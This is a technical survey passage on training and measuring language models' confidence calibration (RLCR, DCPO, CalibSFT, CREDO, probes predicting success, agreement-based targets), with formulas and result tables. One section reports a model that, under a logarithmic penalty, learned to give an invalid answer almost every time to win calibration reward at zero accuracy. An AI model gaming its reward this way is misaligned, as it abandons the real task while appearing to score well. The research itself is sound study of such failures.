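Training makes responses with positive scores more likely. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when outcomes involve chance. The models predicted the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and their reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An honest probability maximises this reward on average.

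Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and a group is split evenly between predictions of 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 earns 0.134 more than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.8 earns 0.405 less. On average, 0.8 therefore earns

$$0.7\times0.134-0.3\times0.405=-0.028$$

relative to 0.7, so training should favour 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, because each group then has scores of exactly 1 and −1. The average becomes 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and training favours 0.8. The rare but large penalty for overconfidence no longer counts for more than the frequent small gain.

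Bereket and Leskovec compared GRPO with two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The comparison used simulated data and a real experiment in which Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell.

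| Algorithm | ECE, simulated data | ECE, gene experiment | AUROC, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the simulated data, GRPO pushed every prediction to the minimum or maximum allowed, 0.01 or 0.99. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four methods, because it depended only on which side of 0.5 a prediction fell. The experiment shows that GRPO's normalisation can prevent calibration even when the reward should produce it. It doesn't explain overconfidence under a correctness reward, because these models were predicting external events.

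### A reward that makes honest confidence pay

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes a trace, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence $q$. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus squared error:

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

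$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

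Not every penalty that rewards honest confidence preserves this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance of being right | Squared penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns about −0.31 on average. The wrong answer earns more until the chance of success reaches about 65%. Increasing the reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

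*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests this with a simple game. The model sees up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and predicts the next draw. It can also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to answer −1 almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but an accuracy of 0. Under the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic penalty did not cause this failure on HotpotQA, where the model trained with it was only slightly less accurate than the one trained with the squared penalty (59.5% against 62.1%) and had a somewhat higher ECE (0.07 against 0.03).

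The main experiments started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. For HotpotQA, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions, so that the dataset would include questions that warranted uncertainty. The table compares stated confidence after RLVR and RLCR with the output of a separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

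| Training set | Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLVR with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLVR with classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, though, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

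Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, adding this discussion to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues claim that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Let $R$ be the correctness of a response, $\phi$ the confidence attached to it, $\bar c$ the average confidence over responses to one question, and $\ell$ the calibration loss. They show that the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative if they conflict, is

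$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \bar c}\;\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

The proof assumes that average confidence exceeds accuracy and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Under these assumptions, making right responses more likely raises average confidence, which was already too high.

The proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target, although the first gradient raises it. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and its confidence is 0.95 in the right ones and 0.85 in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.90, which is 0.40 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 0.60, average confidence rises to 0.91, and the gap shrinks to 0.31. The gap appears to grow, to 0.41, only if the target stays at 0.50.

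With a squared loss and a target that moves with accuracy $\bar a$, the inner product becomes

$$2(\bar c-\bar a)\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)\bigr].$$

This is never negative for an overconfident model. Moving probability from a wrong response to a right one raises accuracy by the full amount moved and average confidence by at most that much. A model can also change its stated confidence without changing its answer. The proof therefore doesn't establish a fundamental conflict, though it may describe training methods that hold the target fixed during each update.

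Calibration rewards can still reduce accuracy in practice. Several later studies reran RLCR, including *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table compares RLVR with RLCR on tasks similar to the training set, using stated confidence.

| Study | Model and task | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
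| | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4 → 56.5 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2 → 65.3 | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6 → 68.2 | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1 → 55.3 | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
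| | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by less than three percentage points, though the drop was larger for Llama-8B. Ma and colleagues' RLVR model reached 60.4% accuracy when it didn't have to state a confidence. Measured against that figure, the loss in their study would be 3.9 points.

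### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

To avoid the supposed conflict, Ma and colleagues developed Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which separates each response's reasoning and answer from its stated confidence. DCPO rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and the stated confidence according to how close it is to a target. Each reward affects only the tokens in its own part.

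The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right responses in its group. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one. The group's share is less noisy than a single result, and the response's own correctness trains the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, using stated confidence:

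| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target from group accuracy only | 60.5 | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target from own correctness only | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3 | 0.258 |

Separating the rewards clearly helped in this experiment, but DCPO's advantage over RLCR was not consistent across reruns. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR on mathematics (0.122 against 0.145) but was slightly less accurate. In Fan and colleagues' rerun, DCPO was four points more accurate, but its ECE was higher (0.217 against 0.159).

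DCPO's reward also has a flaw because it doesn't match the theory behind it. The theory assumes a penalty that is lowest when the model states its honest probability, but DCPO penalizes the absolute distance from the target, which favours the median target over the average. Suppose 60% of responses are right and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. The target is 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the median is 0.8. The model gets the highest average reward by always stating 0.8, although its accuracy is 0.6. With a squared distance, the best report would be 0.6.

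### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

Reinforcement learning can only adjust confidence values that the model states during training. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo3-7B before reinforcement learning, and fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. The gradient for each value is proportional to how often the model states it, so training barely affects rare values. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

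CalibSFT is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between its own correctness (0 or 1) and the model's success rate on that question. About 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the training set includes equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

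Wang and colleagues then applied five reinforcement learning methods that reward calibrated confidence, each with and without this preparation. CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five, on both mathematics and general reasoning. With RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.863, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%.

The supervised stage alone was not enough. On general reasoning, it lowered the untrained model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Adding RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.713.

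Supervised training beforehand can also have side effects. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tried a smaller version, training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on new tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its trace and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the drop came from this formatting error.

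### Reading confidence from two tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that having a model write its confidence as a number causes two problems. First, the model samples the number, so it may state 0.6 on one attempt and 0.9 on the next for the same response. If the two are equally likely, the expected squared error is 0.0225 higher than if the model always stated their average, 0.75. Second, because the number is sampled, the calibration loss can't adjust it directly, so training has to use a reward.

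Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, $H$ and $L$, for high and low confidence. After the answer, it computes confidence from their probabilities:

$$q=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

This resembles P(True), but training uses squared error to move the value directly towards a target like DCPO's. CREDO also gives more weight during training to answers whose outcome differs from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In Fan and colleagues' tests, CREDO was the most accurate method on both mathematics and code and ranked answers best, though RLCR matched its ECE on code.

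CREDO makes it easier to choose which answers to accept. Among the most confident half of answers to mathematics questions, CREDO's were right 98.6% of the time, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR. Its confidence scores also took more distinct values, giving 372 usable thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. However, CREDO requires access to token probabilities, while using a stated confidence requires only the response itself.

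Some of this benefit is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues replaced the GRPO model's sampled confidence score with the average implied by its digit probabilities. On mathematics, removing the sampling noise improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864. The confidence was still too high, and ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, asks the model for a confidence $c_r$ in its reasoning as well as a confidence $c_a$ in its answer. It starts with the RLCR reward and subtracts

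$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2\ \text{ if the answer is right, or }\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

The two $\lambda$ values set the strength of the penalties. A right answer gets the highest reward when both confidences are high, and a wrong answer when both are low.

For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, RL-ARC achieved an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.15, compared with 0.76 and 0.16 for RLCR. For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC's AUROC was only slightly higher than RLCR's (0.60 versus 0.58), but its ECE was lower (0.18 versus 0.22).

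The reward never checks the reasoning itself, so $c_r$ is really another prediction of whether the final answer is right. The extra penalties also change the best answer confidence. If both have strength $\lambda$ and the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the reward is highest at

$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda\,p(1-p)}.$$

The best report is below $p$ unless the answer is certain to be right or wrong. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $p=0.6$, for example, it is about 0.54. Some of the reduction in overconfidence may therefore come from a general push towards lower confidence.

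### Calibration on new tasks

Most of these methods also improved the calibration of stated confidence on tasks unlike their training data. The table gives the ECE, which for CREDO is based on its token-based confidence.

| Study | Training → test | RLVR | RLCR | Later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Binary Rewards* | HotpotQA → six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | |
| | Mathematics → five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | |
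| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics → general reasoning | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.18 (CalibSFT, then RLCR) |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics → reasoning and factual questions | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 (RL-ARC) |
| Fan and colleagues | Code → mathematics | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 (CREDO) |

RLCR cut the ECE by about half in four of the five rows and by about 40% in Wang and colleagues' test, but the remaining errors are large. For example, a model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets, compared with 0.03 on HotpotQA.

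The later methods improved ranking on new tasks less than they improved ECE. CalibSFT raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713, and RL-ARC raised it from 0.66 to 0.69. Much of their gain in ECE probably came from lower overall confidence. RLCR had improved ranking more over RLVR in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where its AUROC on new tasks was 0.68 after training on HotpotQA, compared with 0.50 for RLVR.

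The RLCR model's confidence in competing answers was also inconsistent on new tasks. The researchers sampled several responses to each question, averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer and added the averages. The total should not exceed 1, because only one answer can be right. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets, though by less than the RLVR model's total did.

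## Predicting success from the question alone

Some decisions, such as whether to use a larger model or how many responses to sample, are made before the model answers. They need an estimate, based on the question alone, of expected accuracy, which is the probability that a new response will be correct. Researchers measure the model's success rate on each question in a set with known answers, then train a predictor to estimate that rate for new questions.

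### P(IK), an early predictor

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and marked them. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". With $q$ as the predicted probability, the loss on those copies is

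$$-20\ln q-10\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=2/3$, the measured success rate. Labels of 0 and 1 can therefore teach the model a probability in between.

The prediction came from a value head, an extra output that converts the model's internal state at the last token of the question into one number. Kadavath and colleagues trained the head together with the rest of the model. The table gives results for their largest model (52 billion parameters) after training on trivia alone or on trivia plus arithmetic, story completion and Python programming.

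| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The AUROC measures how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from the rest. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its values were far from the true success rates. P(IK) was too low on most new tasks.

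GSM8K is the closest test of reasoning, because the model wrote out its working before each answer. Neither version of the P(IK) predictor had trained on it. Training on four tasks improved how well P(IK) ranked the questions, but made it too high instead of too low. The Brier scores for GSM8K look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems and a low prediction for every question would score well.

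### How a linear probe works

More recent studies usually leave the language model unchanged and train a separate probe on its internal state. Yang and colleagues build a linear probe as follows:

1. Sample 100 responses to each training question and record the share that are right, $\hat\mu$.
2. Run the model over the question without generating anything. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Keep the lists for the last token.
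3. Average those lists across layers to get a single list, $h$. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it contains 4,096 numbers.
4. Fit one weight for each number, plus a constant, so that the output $s$ is close to $\hat\mu$.

The output and the loss for each question are

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},\qquad -\hat\mu\ln s-(1-\hat\mu)\ln(1-s).$$

This is the loss that Kadavath and colleagues used, divided by the number of samples. For a new question, the user runs the model over its text once and applies the fitted weights.

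Sampling responses takes most of the compute used in training. Drawing 100 samples for each of 7,473 GSM8K training questions produces 747,300 responses. Yang and colleagues found that 10 samples per question worked almost as well, changing the probe's Brier score on GSM8K by no more than 0.0006 for any of three models. The probe learns from thousands of questions, so errors in the success rates estimated for individual questions largely average out.

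### A benchmark of estimators

Yang and colleagues compared probes with two ways of asking the model about a question it had not yet answered. For stated confidence, the model reasoned about its uncertainty and wrote a probability. For P(True), they asked whether it could answer correctly and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Because the model sees only the question, their P(True) is closer to P(IK) than to the original P(True).

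They tested the three estimators on seven datasets and measured each question's true success rate from 100 responses. The Brier scores use that rate as the target. The table compares GSM8K, on which all three models were at least 93% accurate, with AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Accuracy on AIME was 47% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 21% for Qwen3-8B in its non-reasoning mode and 69% for gpt-oss-20b. Arrows show the effect of isotonic regression fitted on training questions.

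| Dataset | Estimator | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Stated confidence | 0.044 → 0.040 | 0.046 → 0.041 | 0.025 → 0.025 |
| | P(True) | 0.127 → 0.039 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.030 → 0.026 |
| | Probe | 0.036 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| | Agreement, 20 samples | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| AIME | Stated confidence | 0.213 → 0.154 | 0.409 → 0.133 | 0.058 → 0.055 |
| | P(True) | 0.179 → 0.176 | 0.473 → 0.090 | 0.145 → 0.085 |
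| | Probe | 0.109 | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| | Agreement, 20 samples | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.040 |

The low scores on GSM8K are weak evidence about the quality of the estimators, because a constant prediction equal to the model's average accuracy would score at most about 0.06 for Olmo and Qwen and 0.04 for gpt-oss-20b. AIME is more informative, though it has only 90 test questions. Predicting Qwen's average accuracy on every AIME question would score at most 0.166, and both of Qwen's unadjusted estimates of its own success did much worse. Isotonic regression reduced the error of P(True) from 0.473 to 0.090, so P(True) contained useful information about which problems were easier, but its values were far too high.

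The best estimator depended on the model. The probe was best on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was best on all seven, but on TriviaQA and SimpleQA it beat the probe only after isotonic regression. That model reasons before replying, so it may have tried to solve the problem while estimating its chances. If so, its estimate wasn't made before reasoning.

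Probes can also fail on the kind of question they were trained on. Qwen's probe for GPQA had only 348 training questions, and its predictions had a rank correlation of −0.01 with the true success rates.

The probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute per question than generating a single token. P(True) takes one token for Olmo and Qwen, but a full response for gpt-oss-20b. Stated confidence often takes hundreds of tokens, and agreement takes several full responses. On AIME, the probe was nearly as accurate as agreement over 20 samples for Olmo and more accurate for Qwen. However, training the probe requires sampled responses. With ten samples per training question, the probe uses less total compute than ten-sample agreement only after the user has asked more new questions than the training set contained.

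These estimates can help divide computation between questions. Yang and colleagues used them to decide how many responses to sample for each MATH problem. Allocating by either the probe or stated confidence solved more problems than splitting the same budget equally. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a separate probe for each of several models and reasoning settings, then sent each question to the model and setting with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, this routing matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort and cost about 70% less.

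### From trivia to mathematics

A probe fitted on one subject may not work on another. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models in *No Answer Needed*, using an even simpler probe. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, then scored each new question by its position along the line between the two averages.

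After training on trivia, the probe had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on other trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. A yes-or-no classifier based on the same method was right 50% of the time on GSM8K after training on trivia, and 65–67% of the time after training on GSM8K. The classifier was weak even when trained on GSM8K, so the change of subject was only part of the difficulty.

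Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on plain sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. The probe's weakness seems to be specific to questions with several steps. Their GSM8K prompts also showed example answers without working, and the models solved only 11–44% of the problems, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether a probe can predict success after a reasoning trace.

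Yang and colleagues' results do involve written reasoning, and they show how badly the predicted probabilities can transfer between datasets. Qwen's probe trained on MATH had a Brier score of 0.857 on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 3.1% of the time, so the probe must have predicted success on nearly every question. For Olmo, a probe trained on trivia scored 0.138 on GSM8K, compared with 0.036 for one trained on GSM8K. For gpt-oss-20b, the trivia probe scored 0.027, slightly better than the GSM8K probe, but this is weak evidence of transfer because any consistently high prediction scores well on a dataset where the model is 96% accurate. Training one probe on both trivia and GSM8K worked nearly as well for Olmo on each dataset as training separate probes.

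### More reasoning makes success harder to predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort and trained new probes for each. They used the probes to predict the model's success rate on about 3,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for schools, and whether a majority vote over five responses would be right on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. They also trained a predictor that used only weighted counts of the words in the question.

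| Target and measure | Predictor | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, rank correlation | Linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| | Word counts | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Majority vote, AUROC | Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | Nonlinear probe | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| | Word counts | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Difficulty for students, rank correlation | Linear probe | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

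The linear probe became worse at predicting success as effort rose, even though it could still predict which problems students find difficult. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the success signal in the activations harder to read with a linear map. The nonlinear probe recovered much of the lost performance for the majority vote, but for the success rate it did worse than the linear one, falling from 0.44 to 0.11.

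From low to high effort, the word counts' correlation with the success rate fell about as much as the probe's, so the probe's lead barely changed, from 0.16 to 0.15. If the activations alone had lost information, that lead should have shrunk more. More likely, success itself became harder to predict from the question, because more of it depended on what happened during the trace. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that models can't easily predict their own answers in advance when they reason before answering.

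Measurement problems may also contribute. Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled only five responses per question from gpt-oss-20b, and as accuracy rises, more questions tie at a perfect score and can't be ranked against each other. The majority-vote result on AIME 2025 is especially fragile because the model solved 93.3% of the 30 problems at high effort, so the AUROC depends on two wrong answers.

### Partly written traces and code

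If success depends on the trace, reading part of it should improve the prediction. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing Before Saying* by training small neural networks, called probes, on the activations of two instruction-tuned models. They used equal numbers of right and wrong responses to problems from three mathematics datasets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the probes predicted the outcome correctly. The text-only column is for BERT, an older language model that they trained on the wording of the question.

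| Model | Dataset | Text only, before the trace (%) | Probe, before the trace (%) | Probe, halfway (%) | Probe, full response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra) | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| | Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| | Chinese school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA (algebra) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| | Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
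| | Chinese school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

Giving the probes half of the reasoning trace improved their predictions surprisingly little over using the question alone. The clearest gains came on AQuA, with the complete response. One possible reason is that Afzal and colleagues cut off every response at 512 tokens. Some answers probably failed because the model reached this limit before finishing, which a probe could partly predict from a long or complicated question. They also generated only one response per question, at temperature 0, so their probes predict a single outcome, not a success rate.

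Predicting success before generation has worked better for code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first program would pass its tests, using 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden state that was linearly predictable from prompt length, the probe still reached 0.842.

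Length is a weak control, however, because the wording of a programming task can reveal much more about its difficulty than its length does. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B predicted whether any of five attempts would pass with an AUROC of 0.91, but a predictor using only how often each word appeared in the task reached 0.86.

### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

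A probe can predict a model's success without detecting self-knowledge. If a question is hard for every model, the probe only needs to detect that difficulty. Whether it detects self-knowledge or only difficulty hardly matters for choosing which model to use, but it does matter for the claim that a model knows its own limits.

A probe that predicts success better than a text-only predictor may still be measuring only general difficulty, because a large language model understands a question better than BERT or a word count does. General difficulty could also explain why P(IK) responds to new information. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% after they added an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, but the article would make the question easier for any reader.

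A better control is to predict one model's success from another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Over all questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its success better than another model's did. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so whatever predicted one model's success also predicted the other's.

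Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Each model's own activations now predicted its success better on factual questions, but gave no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits with a model having some private information about whether it has retrieved a fact.

A model's own probe has only a small advantage over another model's. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B to the comparison, the gain in AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 for the three original models, averaged over layers. Their figures imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Part of the gain may also arise because the other model's probe detects signs of that model's own success, which predict the wrong outcome when one model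 succeeds and the other fails. That would still mean the activations contain information specific to one model, but not that the activations of the model being predicted contain much of it.

Kadavath and colleagues had found a similarly small effect with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one model got right, each model's average P(IK) was about 0.06 higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. One model's success was predicted better by training that model (AUROC 0.872) than by training the other (0.846), but for the other model's success, it made no difference which model was trained.

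*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that larger models had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. After training on MMLU questions and responses, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted each other's correctness about as well as their own. The predictors were also given the response, so the result is less direct evidence about whether a model can predict its success from the question alone. The result also averages over all the questions, and Ashuach and colleagues found that agreement between models can hide a small signal available only to the model itself in such an average.

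## Training a model to state its own success rate in one pass

Sampling 20 responses to measure agreement takes 20 times as much compute for every question. Developers can instead do the repeated sampling only during training. They sample several responses to each training question, turn them into a target between 0 and 1, and train the model to give that number in a single run. In some methods the model writes the number as text, while in others an extra output or a small separate predictor supplies it.

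### Agreement or success rate

The training target can be the sampled responses' agreement rate, which needs no reference answers, or their success rate, which is the share that are right. The success rate estimates expected accuracy but requires a reference answer for every training question.

Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of two kinds of word problem. On the first kind, nine of ten samples give the right answer. On the second, only one of ten is right, and the other nine give the same wrong answer because the model misreads the question in the same way.

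| Problem | Agreement target | Success-rate target |
|---|---|---|
| Usually read correctly | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Usually misread | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A model trained on agreement learns to state a confidence of 0.9 for both kinds of question, although only half of its answers are right. A model trained on success rates learns to state 0.9 for one kind and 0.1 for the other if it can tell them apart, and 0.5 for both if it can't.

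### Learning agreement from pairs of responses

Measuring agreement accurately on every training question takes many samples. Zollo and colleagues avoid this with binary agreement calibration, which needs only two responses per question. The response to be scored is labeled 1 if its answer matches that of the second response, and 0 if it doesn't.

A single label reveals little about one question, but the labels are right on average. If an answer's true agreement rate is 0.7, a new response matches it 70% of the time. Let $B$ be the label, $S$ the true agreement rate and $U$ any score computed from the first response, such as its average token probability. Then

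$$\mathbb E[B\mid U]=\mathbb E[S\mid U].$$

If 200 responses have similar scores and 140 of their checks match, a new response with that score gets a confidence of about 0.7.

One version applies isotonic regression to the average token probability. The other trains a predictor on the model's internal state at the end of the response, then recalibrates it on separate questions. Zollo and colleagues tested both on the same nine reasoning-trained models and 36 combinations as before, using 400 training questions per dataset.

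| Confidence signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on pairs | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| Internal state, trained on pairs | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Internal state, trained on correctness | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 further samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Both versions had a slightly lower ECE than the agreement rate they were trained to predict. This is probably because they give similar confidence to many different answers, so overconfidence in some cancels underconfidence in others. The Brier scores and AUROCs show how much information about individual answers the two versions lose.

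Calibration remained difficult on new kinds of question. When Zollo and colleagues trained on one of two mathematics datasets and tested on the other, recalibrating the token probability raised its ECE from 0.101 to 0.140. The version based on the internal state had an ECE of 0.095.

They also prove that the calibration error measured against agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of training questions grows. The error measured against correctness can stay large. If $C$ is the confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

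$$\bigl|\mathbb E[Z\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb E[S\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb E[Z-S\mid C]\bigr|.$$

The method reduces only the first term on the right. The second term is the difference between accuracy and agreement, which includes the effect of shared errors.

### Correcting agreement with a few known answers

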